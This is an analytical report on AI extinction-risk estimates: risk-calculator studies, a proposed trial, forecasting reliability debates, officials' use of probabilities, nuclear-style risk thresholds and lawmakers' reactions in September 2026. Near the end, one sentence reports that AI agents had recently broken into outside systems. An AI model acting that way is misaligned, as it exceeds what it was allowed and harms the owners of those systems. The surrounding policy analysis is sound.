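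In all these studies, the risk was at least partly the user's own. The trial closest to existential risk in this respect is *An Online Application to Explain Community Immunity with Personalized Avatars*, which tested a web application about how vaccination protects a whole community. The application raised users' perception of the risk on both objective and subjective measures. It worked better on people with a collectivist outlook, and some of its effects were negative among more individualist people.

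### Intentions

Visitors to the COVID-19 site also rated, on a five-point scale, whether they were now more or less willing to go to events. After viewing the map, they moved an average of 0.41 points towards "less willing", or about 0.39 standard deviations. The quiz had a similar effect overall, but the effect depended on how people had guessed.

| Guesses in the quiz | People who gave a rating | Average change in willingness |
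|---|---|---|
| Too low by more than 10 points | 751 | −0.51 |
| Within 10 points | 874 | −0.28 |
| Too high by more than 10 points | 593 | −0.01 |

If the quiz had only corrected mistakes, willingness to go out would have stayed the same in the middle row and risen in the bottom row. Neither happened, so part of the effect looks like general caution, or like people giving the answer they think is expected when a page about infection asks whether they are "MORE or LESS willing" to take part. Sinclair and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no control group and no rating from before the visit. The 11,169 people in their data were only about 7% of the site's roughly 170,000 visitors in those four months.

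According to Bates, the 2021 experiment made people who had overestimated the risk feel better about 12 of 15 everyday activities and made those who had underestimated it warier, except about grocery shopping. Evaluations need to report these two groups separately, because a tool that makes everyone more cautious can produce the same average change as one that makes everyone more accurate.

The COVID-19 site received 2.8 times as many quizzes from counties that voted Democratic in 2020 as from Republican ones, and its feedback changed willingness less in more Republican counties. Guesses were about equally inaccurate in both groups of counties, so the difference in response seems to come from how people used the information.

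The evidence from cancer prevention is less encouraging. *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour* reviews randomised trials in which people learned about their own risk. It finds no effect on their intention to go for screening and limited evidence that they became less keen on tanning. By contrast, the personal feedback about immunity and the application about community immunity increased people's intention to get vaccinated.

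### Behaviour

The cancer trials found no effect on attendance at screening either. In the Cochrane review *Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests*, Edwards, Naik and colleagues (2021) consider the evidence for higher uptake weak and warn that most of it concerns breast and bowel cancer. The cancer review cites an odds ratio of 0.95 from an earlier Cochrane review, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.15. If 60 out of 100 people would have gone for screening anyway, this odds ratio means that about 59 would go instead, with a range from 54 to 63.

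However, personal risk figures made people less ambivalent and brought their preferences closer to what doctors recommended for them. Someone at low risk may sensibly skip a test that someone at high risk should take, so a tool can improve many decisions without changing the number of people who take the test. Improving decisions in this way would be a reasonable aim for an existential-risk calculator too, but a tool that achieved it could look like a failure if judged only by attendance.

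The most popular medical calculators convert risk into a "heart age". They take a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next five or ten years and find the age at which someone with ideal readings would have the same chance. *Experiences of a National Web-Based Heart Age Calculator for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* reports that one campaign reached 2.7 million users in 13 countries and almost 600,000 people completed a British version within five months.

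*Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication* describes five trials, with 9,582 patients, that combined heart age with other help such as counselling. In four of them, patients controlled their risk better than those who received usual care, for up to a year. In one of the five, Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues gave 2,844 employees an interactive heart age tool, a spoken percentage or usual care, and found more exercise, less smoking and lower blood pressure, cholesterol and weight. These trials can't show how much of the benefit came from heart age rather than the other help.

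It is also unclear whether a heart age works better than a percentage. Only one trial compared both formats with usual care, and lifestyle, blood pressure, cholesterol and weight changed in the same direction with either. Bonner, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Should heart age calculators be used alongside absolute cardiovascular disease risk assessment?*, point out that national estimates in the United States, Britain and China give most people a heart age above their actual age. Only people with a high absolute risk are likely to benefit from medication, so the more striking format could worry others into taking drugs they don't need.

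*Individual feedback on risk for acquiring SARS-CoV-2 infection failed to change future risk behaviours* (Takahashi, Nohara and Kawachi, 2026) followed users of a calculator that multiplies its inputs, as most existential-risk calculators do. The microCOVID tool multiplies the risk of an activity by the number of people present and the risk each of them poses, and gives the result in one-in-a-million chances of infection. The government of Iwate, a Japanese prefecture, used it to score residents who answered surveys on the messaging app LINE. Residents could ask to see their score, and more than 80% did. The study compared what residents who asked and residents who didn't ask had done by the next survey. The shares below are calculated from its counts.

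| Period | Change in risk group | Saw their score | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2021 | Low to high | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| July–October 2021 | High to low | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| October 2021–January 2022 | High to low | 38% | 68% |

All three differences were statistically significant in models that adjusted for age, sex, occupation and area, but only the middle one favours feedback. Nearly everyone improved in that period, whether or not they saw a score, so something else must have caused the improvement, probably the course of the epidemic. The bottom row compares 73 people with 19. Residents chose whether to see their score, so the two groups may have differed from the start, which could hide a real effect in either direction. Still, the study gives no sign that a personal risk figure reliably changed how people lived.

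The best evidence that a risk figure can change behaviour comes from the American housing market. In late 2020, the property site Redfin showed a randomly chosen group of its users a flood score from 1 to 10 for each home they viewed, along with the home's chance of flooding over 30 years. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) tracks the searches of 17.5 million users and, for those who used a Redfin agent, their offers and purchases. Users did not know they were in an experiment, and the score was about two thirds of the way down the page.

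| Outcome | Users compared | Effect of the flood scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flood risk of homes viewed, after two months | Those who had been viewing high-risk homes | 12% lower |
| Flood score of homes they made offers on | Those who had been viewing high-risk homes | About 57% lower |
| Whether they toured a home, made an offer or bought | All | No significant change |
| Sale price of a high-risk home | All Redfin viewers saw the score, compared with none | $7,000 (1.7%) lower |

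These actions involve a great deal of money, and random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. Buyers accepted less walkable neighbourhoods to get a safer house, but did not change their price range or number of bedrooms. People in Democratic and Republican counties reacted in much the same way, unlike users of the COVID-19 site.

The effect was concentrated in a small part of the market. According to Redfin's summary, people who had been viewing homes below the severe and extreme risk categories did not significantly change the risk of the homes they bid on. Fairweather and colleagues estimate that if every buyer saw the scores, the price of high-risk homes would fall by 21% instead of 1.7%. This estimate assumes that the effect grows linearly from Redfin's 8% of the market to all of it, which is a large extrapolation. The trial's public registration, *Expecting Climate Change* (Metcalfe,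 2024), dates from October 2024, more than three years after the experiment ended, so it cannot show which outcomes the researchers had planned to test.

Sinclair and colleagues report that two months after the COVID-19 feedback of 2026, participants said they had been vaccinated at 2 to 14 times the national rate. Relying on self-reports weakens this evidence, and people who volunteer for a study of immunity may be more willing than most to get a vaccine.

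### How much of this carries over to existential risk

Where tools did change beliefs or behaviour, the figure was usually new to the reader. The flood scores had their largest effect on searches for the roughly 2.5% of American homes that the new model rated as high-risk and the government's maps did not. The effect was also larger for people searching far from where they lived, who knew less about the area. In the 2021 experiment, surprise drove the change. The figures came from data that users had not supplied, and users saw them while choosing between a risky option and a safer one.

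An existential-risk calculator has no such data, so it can surprise people only about what their own assumptions imply. The COVID-19 quiz shows that even interested people misjudge how small chances add up, so users may be surprised by how large a small annual risk becomes over a century. They may also be surprised to find that two of their beliefs conflict.

A home buyer who sees a bad flood score can look at another house, but people can't act so easily on an estimate of extinction risk. They are more like homeowners, who already live with their flood risk. Fairweather and colleagues mention a survey experiment in which Conell-Price and Mulder told homeowners the flood risk of their current house. Those who had underestimated the risk did not change their minds, perhaps because the news was unwelcome and they could not easily do much about it.

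Some tools do suggest an action. *About P(doom) calculator* links to a statement on superintelligence that visitors can sign and to PauseAI, a campaign to pause the development of dangerous AI. Supporting either would not noticeably lower a visitor's own risk, but people sometimes act on dangers they share. The trial of the community immunity application offers some support for this, because the application raised people's intention to get vaccinated. But unlike signing a statement, getting vaccinated also protects the person who does it. The negative effects among individualists suggest that appealing to a shared danger could put some users off.

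The sliders themselves may also lead users to overestimate risks. In British experiments on the risk of dying from COVID-19, many people estimated that someone with no risk factors had a 5–20% chance of dying if infected, which was far too high. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* suggests that for many people an average risk "feels like" 50%, or the middle of the slider. If users of an existential-risk calculator enter 20% for each of three steps but would say 5% after more thought, their result is 64 times (4³) what their more considered estimates would give.

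A change in users' estimates is also weaker evidence of success for an existential-risk calculator than for the COVID-19 site. When users of that site moved towards its figures, they were approaching estimates drawn from testing and blood surveys, but no such estimate exists for extinction. If people doubled their estimate of extinction risk after ten minutes of adjusting sliders, the likely cause would be the default values or the wording, because they would have received no new evidence about extinction. A large effect on stated risk would therefore be a reason to distrust the tool.

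On balance, the evidence gives reason to expect that a good calculator would help people see what their beliefs imply and which assumption matters most. It gives much less reason to expect lasting changes in behavior, unless the calculator comes with an action people consider worthwhile. Both expectations rest on analogy, and a trial could test them for much less money than it took to study the housing market.

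### A trial that could settle it

The trial would randomly assign people to one of four web pages. Three of them explain Carlsmith's six steps and show the published answers of the superforecasters and of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers.

| Group | Page |
|---|---|
| Low start | Sliders that start at the superforecasters' answers, which multiply to 0.2% |
| High start | The same sliders, starting at Kokotajlo's answers, which multiply to 44% |
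| Text only | The same explanation and both sets of answers, without sliders |
| Control | A page of similar length on an unrelated subject |

Comparing the low-start group with the text-only group shows what the sliders add to the same information. The difference between the high-start and low-start groups shows whether the defaults influence what people believe, and the difference between the text-only and control groups shows whether people learn anything from the explanation. A trial that compared only a calculator with an unrelated page could not separate the effect of the sliders from the effect of reading about AI.

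Participants should come from a general survey panel, because people who seek out an existential risk calculator are a small and unusual group. Before seeing the page, they would state their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, how sure they are, and their politics, and answer a few questions on individualism. They would answer the main questions again right after the page and two months later, the interval used in the most recent COVID-19 study, with a separate measure for each outcome.

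- **Recall.** After two months, participants say which event and period the page was about. Those who used sliders also give their own result.
- **Understanding.** They answer ten questions that have right answers. What happens to the total if one step becomes half as likely? Does the result count as evidence about AI? Is a risk of 5% by 2070 a yearly figure?
- **Perceived risk.** They give a direct estimate, in percent and as "1 in X", and then their answers to the six steps. Nobody can mark the estimate right or wrong, but researchers can check how far it lies from the product of the steps.
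- **Intention.** They say how likely they are to read more, donate or contact a politician.
- **Behaviour.** They receive a $5 bonus, which they can keep or divide among several charities, some of which work on AI risk. The researchers also record who follows a link to write to their representative.

A written task would show more than tick-box questions. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a study of a visualisation of the uses of facial recognition, participants wrote an email to regulators, explored either the visualisation or an ordinary dashboard, and then did a second written task. In a study of risk calculators, participants could write to a politician about AI. Readers who don't know which page each participant saw could then judge whether the letter gives reasons, states a time period and admits uncertainty.

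The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth finding. If d is that effect in standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. With the effect size of 0.35 from the immunity experiment, n is 128. Assuming an effect that large would be optimistic for a tool that has no personal data to show. A d of 0.2 is safer and raises n to 392. Halving d to 0.1 would raise n to 1,568.

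The plan above has three main comparisons, which give chance three opportunities to produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5% by three changes the 1.96 to 2.39, so

n = 2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 522.

Four groups then need a total of 2,088 people at the end. If 30% drop out within two months, the researchers have to recruit about 3,000 (2,088 / 0.7).

Behaviour needs a larger sample, because few people act. Suppose 5% of the control group would follow the link to their representative, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 8%. For two proportions, the formula becomes

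n = (2.39 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² = 1,404,

or about 5,600 people in four groups, with no allowance for dropout since the researchers record the click on the day. With 3,000 people, the trial could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to a little over 9%. A team that can afford no more than that should make understanding the main outcome and treat a null result on behaviour as inconclusive.

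The researchers should register the outcomes and the three comparisons before they recruit anyone. They should also decide in advance how to handle estimates as different as zero, one in a million and 99%. Comparing medians is simplest, since a few very high answers would distort the means. If the high-start group still gives clearly higher probabilities than the low-start group after two months, calculator makers should leave their sliders blank until the user chooses an answer.

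## Whether and how policymakers use the numbers

A government that restricts AI because of an extinction probability has to defend that probability to the people affected. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no published figure is good enough for this. They object to laws that rely on such forecasts because they think a state should not limit people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject, but they don't mind researchers or companies making the forecasts. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, for example, the companies and their users could fairly ask where the number came from.

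### The case against using them

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk by pointing to the record of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different but equally sensible group might change the estimate by 20%, which is tolerable for an insurer. For AI, people have suggested reference classes such as extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build AI far more capable than themselves, or lose control of it.

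A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. This is much less well supported than the asteroid estimates, and it is irrelevant to whether people could control the system.

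Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

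A forecaster could still ask for trust on the strength of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster errs on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. With the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the average cost works out at

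0.01³ / 3, or about 0.0000003 per question.

Luck changes the score on a single question by a few tenths. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

These numbers are so large because the rare events are mixed in with ordinary ones. Someone who looks only at the 1% forecasts needs far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because a true rate of 1% would produce such a run only 5% of the time (0.99^300). So a forecaster's record can show a habit of overstating rare events. But the same test for forecasts of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions, and skill at forecasting other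 rare events may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The suspicion about forecasters fits the tournament poorly, since few of its superforecasters had ties to effective altruism and their estimates were low.

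Another of their reasons is that scoring rules reward high answers from uncertain forecasters. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. A decision-maker should also use the mean, for the same reason as in a Monte Carlo simulation, so the higher answer isn't a bias.

They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want restrictive laws carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule about when governments may restrict people, but it is not evidence that the estimates are too high.

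Even a well-founded number might not help a policymaker who has no intuition for what it means. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would set the threshold for optimism about a thousand times lower. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears.

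### Replies to the case

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government cannot avoid the number by refusing to state it. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Count only the 8 billion people now alive, and value each life at $10 million, which is roughly what American regulators do. If p is the risk without the measure, the measure is worth its cost when

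p × 0.1 × 8 billion × $10 million > $100 billion,

or when p is above about 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the measure would not work. Words such as "negligible" also imply a probability, and leave the listener to guess which one.

The same sum shows why Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of this kind of argument. With so many lives at stake, a guess of 1 in 10,000 would justify the measure eight times over, and a guess of 1% would justify something far more drastic. They compare the argument to Pascal's wager, which says people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt. The weakest input may not be p. A reader of their essay points out that policy depends on how much a measure would reduce the risk, the "tenth" in this example. The risk without any safety work is hard to define, because a company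 that wants to sell an AI system has to make it do roughly what customers want.

Uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They say governments should reject limits on AI development because such limits would probably increase existential risk, but they also say nobody can estimate that risk. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. Another reader asked why the policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. Applying both tests is fairer than applying either alone, but fewer policies would pass.

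A third reply is that explicit forecasts let people see who was wrong, whereas a phrase like "probably won't" is much harder to score. In the middle of December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

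Judging forecasters by their record works well for events with a deadline, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects. It works badly for extinction because, in the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with the risk that participants expected by 2100. A bad record can therefore discredit someone's view of AI progress but is little evidence about their p(doom). The tournament has also weakened the essay's advice that anyone who must use these numbers should prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts. The two groups have since turned out about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were further off on AI.

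### Why the estimates spread so widely

The blogger titotal reaches a similar verdict through a different argument in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Several of the eight reasons have come up already, including that errors multiply along a chain of steps and that groups settle around the first number a prominent person gives. Titotal accepts that every estimate of existential risk is partly made up, and asks why these estimates vary so much more than other guesses.

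A probability can be arbitrarily small, so a guess at the chance of extinction from bioterrorism could be wrong by a factor of a million, and the person guessing couldn't tell from the question. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania, by contrast, knows it is above ten thousand and below a few billion, which limits how wrong even a careless guess can be.

Good data may not help if they describe much smaller events. Titotal takes a power law that researchers fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over some fifty years, extends it to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a probability of 3 in a billion over the next fifty years. This estimate is of very little use because the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the extension covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

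People can also overstate a risk by trying to be humble. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years, because being 99% confident that it won't erupt would seem arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is about 700 times lower. Ignorance about a subject is a reason to look for a base rate, and most dramatic events a person could name will not happen in a given period.

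The experiment in which people answered either in percent or as "1 in X" is titotal's best evidence that an estimate can depend on how the question is asked. The post compares 5% with 1 in 30 million, but those figures come from different questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute passage it quotes, the median for extinction from any cause was 5% when people answered in percent and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X", a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

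Titotal concludes that the estimates are more confusing than informative. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, titotal lists errors that can make estimates too low as well as too high, including assuming that the future will resemble the present. The spread of estimates is therefore no reason to pick the low end.

The replies do not answer the strongest part of this criticism, which is that nobody has shown any particular p(doom) to be accurate, and a survey average would not satisfy a company that has to withdraw a product because of it. But governments need not leave probabilities out, because they can ask whether a decision would be the same across the range that informed people defend. The $100 billion measure is worth its cost at both the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%, provided it would cut the risk by a tenth. The government should therefore study whether the measure would do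 that before it spends more effort on estimating p.

### What officials do with numbers

Many officials resist numerical probabilities because they fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers. In one scenario, the officials used a seven-point scale to rate their support for sending soldiers to a Syrian compound to rescue three American aid workers held by the Islamic State group. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if they were, the soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive. Others read the same scenario with probabilities of 65% and 80% in place of those phrases.

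Using numbers instead of words did not make any of the groups more willing to act. Among 199 officials at one military college, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main sample of 208 officials, who read three kinds of scenario, support for action fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. A group of 1,458 members of the public became clearly more cautious.

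Friedman and colleagues do not know whether this caution came from clearer thinking or from a dislike of acting on numbers. It may have arisen because numbers can be multiplied. An official who reads 65% and 80% can work out that the whole rescue has a 52% chance of success, but one who reads "likely" and "very likely" may think the odds are good. The same would apply to the six steps of Carlsmith's argument.

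Numbers did more harm when officials had to produce them. Officials in the main sample also estimated the chance that various statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or one of seven phrases. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, because they gave more answers near 0 or 100. Other ways of scoring the phrases reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the difference was not significant. So a legislature could reasonably ask trained forecasters for numerical estimates of existential risk without asking every member for one.

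The political scientist Friedman later collected 63,130 such judgements from 1,894 officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Statements the officials called 90% likely were true only 58% of the time. Being less certain about every judgement would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

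These were quick survey answers, and professional analysis can look different. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them too cautious. He found that the officials were especially prone to false positives, too readily judging statements to be true. If they do the same with catastrophes, they might overrate the danger, but how they handle a 90% risk doesn't show how they would judge a 1% risk.

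In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are vague. They rounded each of 888,328 forecasts of world events to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used words instead of a number. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score after rounding, where a higher score means a less accurate forecast.

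| Scale after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases in the 2015 US guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Likely or unlikely | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' median losses in the last two rows, 55% and 142%, are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Vague language therefore does the most harm when the forecaster is good. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme estimates slightly improved accuracy at the median, probably because many were overconfident.

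Friedman and colleagues could test only forecasts that resolved soon, after 76 days on average. Their result supports using numerical probabilities for questions such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by the spring, but it can't show that the difference between 3% and 6% is meaningful for extinction by 2100.

The width of a range matters as well as its central estimate. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) gave policymakers, aid workers and researchers the results of studies of development programmes. Vivalt explains in *Variance neglect* that they were looking for two habits, and they found that participants did both: they learned more from good news than from bad, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

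A simple formula shows what the second habit does. If V₀ is the variance of someone's earlier belief and V₁ is the variance of the study's result, then

new estimate = old estimate + w × (result − old estimate), with w = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁).

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and a study finds 7 points. If the study's standard deviation is 1, the weight on the study, w, is 0.9 and the official's new estimate should be 6.5 points. If the study's standard deviation is 5, w is 0.26 and the estimate should rise only to 3.3. An official who neglects the variance revises the estimate by about the same amount in both cases. Such an official could hear "12.6%, with groups at 0.1% and 25%" and remember only the 12.6%.

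Policymakers can also give more weight to who recommends a programme than to its estimated effect. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers were willing to give up 5.4 percentage points of enrolment for a programme that a local expert recommended, which is more than most programmes achieve. All of these experiments concerned matters that officials deal with regularly. Extinction is further from their experience, so they may rely even more on the source of an estimate.

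### Words, grids and registers

In 1961, the American military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report said he had meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

American intelligence agencies now give their phrases fixed meanings. The Director of National Intelligence set these in 2015.

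| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

By this scale, Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is "very unlikely" and his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is "remote". His 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI have no phrase, because they fall below the lowest band, 1–5%. The scale suits questions such as whether a country is building a missile, but much of the disagreement about existential risk falls within or below that lowest band.

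Agencies use different vocabularies for likelihood. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2015 guidelines contained 34 terms and told analysts not to state likelihoods as percentages. Better wording helps somewhat. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based scales on evidence of how people understand each term. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

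Agencies also report their confidence, which readers easily mistake for probability. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the two. A 50% chance can rest on strong evidence, as with a fair coin, or on almost none. When American agencies reported in 2017 that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the election, two of them had "high confidence" and a third "moderate confidence", but the report gave no probability. A policymaker could separate confidence from probability by asking Lohn's questions about the strength of the evidence on each side.

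The British government's National Risk Register places hazards on a grid of likelihood and impact, each with five levels in the 2023 edition. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks. The officials who compile it assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard, which excludes the most extreme possibilities.

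Extinction estimates would fall in different likelihood bands on this grid. Converted to five-year probabilities at a constant rate, Hubinger's 10% in a decade becomes 5.1%, in the second-highest band. Ord's 10% in a century becomes 0.5%, two bands lower, and the superforecasters' figure becomes 0.02%, in the lowest band. The grid's top impact level starts at about a thousand deaths, so a severe pandemic and human extinction would get the same impact score. The 2023 register avoided these problems by describing AI as a chronic risk, outside the grid.

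A 2022 US law required the government to assess catastrophic risks to civilisation. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the government, published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It covers AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Any such comparison runs into the reference-class problem again, because it has to set hazards with a long record beside AI, which has none.

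A panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report for governments. The first edition, in January 2025, said that expert views on losing control of AI range from considering it implausible to considering it likely, and did not choose a probability. This describes expert opinion honestly but leaves each government to decide how much risk to accept.

### Tolerable risk

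Nuclear regulators have had to decide for decades how much risk to tolerate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

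Extinction would kill every member of the public, so anyone can compare the published estimates with these limits. The yearly figures assume the risk is the same every year, and Ord's estimate also covers outcomes in which people survive.

| Estimate for AI | Yearly risk | British category |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | Intolerable |
| Concerned group, 25% by 2100 | 1 in 270 | Intolerable |
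| Ord, 10% in a century | 1 in 950 | Intolerable |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Reduce where practicable |
| Sceptical group, 0.1% by 2100 | 1 in 77,000 | Reduce where practicable |

None of the five is "broadly acceptable", and even the sceptics' figure is 13 times too high for that category. By British nuclear standards, both sides of the dispute should therefore support some effort to reduce the risk, though they would still disagree about whether development may continue in the meantime. The limits may also be too lenient here, because regulators wrote them for accidents that leave the rest of society intact.

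Someone has to show which category a system belongs to. A nuclear operator does this with fault trees and failure rates for pumps and valves. No AI developer could show that a system's yearly risk of causing extinction is below 1 in a million, and no regulator could show that it is above 1 in 10,000. Almost no advanced system would pass if the law put the burden of proof on the developer, and almost all would pass if it put the burden on the regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that advocates of restrictions must justify their estimates therefore settles most of the policy question against restrictions, whatever the estimates are.

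In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a way around this. A company would first set a limit on risk, for instance that a system must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then work out which abilities could take a system over that limit, and test for them. They advise companies to base most decisions on the tests, because they think nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough. The step from risk to ability is still a judgement, like the experts' curves in SaferAI's models, but outsiders can check whether the system has the ability.

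### Congress in September 2026

Hubinger's unusually prominent estimate of more than 10% within a decade drew responses from American lawmakers. The Indian Express collected the first of these, from about 10 September. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". His committee oversees the department that employs the government's AI safety researchers. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House of Representatives, asked for a special session on AI.

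None of the lawmakers in that account repeated the 10% or any other probability. They were responding to Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, which did not include a percentage.

The measures under discussion also predated the warning. In July, six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits for the developers of the most powerful models, by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. The same month, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had said that a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address catastrophic risks. Klobuchar wanted it to require companies to test their models with government experts. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors on 9 September, the day after the warning, so the state's lawmakers had almost certainly written it before they heard from Coxon or Hubinger.

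Other leaders were unmoved. President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about losing to China. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, agreed that rules were necessary but did not want to lose America's lead over China. It also quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that doubted whether people who build AI have "special knowledge" of machines that do not exist yet. This doubt is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, and it applies to Hubinger's figure, for which he published no model.

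Any change in policy could have had several causes other than the 10% estimate. AI agents had recently broken into outside systems. Safety researchers were leaving their companies and giving interviews, and OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules that week. The warning also came from people inside Anthropic, and Vivalt and colleagues' experiment suggests that a trusted source can sway officials by itself. A better test would use three versions of the same briefing for legislative staff, one without the 10% estimate, one with it, and one with the range of estimates and the evidence behind them, then ask staff which bills they would recommend.

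The case for the bills did not depend on a particular estimate of the risk. Audits and testing could be worthwhile at the sceptics' 0.1% or at Hubinger's 10%, and they might catch ordinary security failures even if the risk of extinction is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could support such measures without accepting anyone's p(doom). None of the bills would have stopped companies from training more powerful systems, a step that would be much harder to defend without saying how large the risk is.
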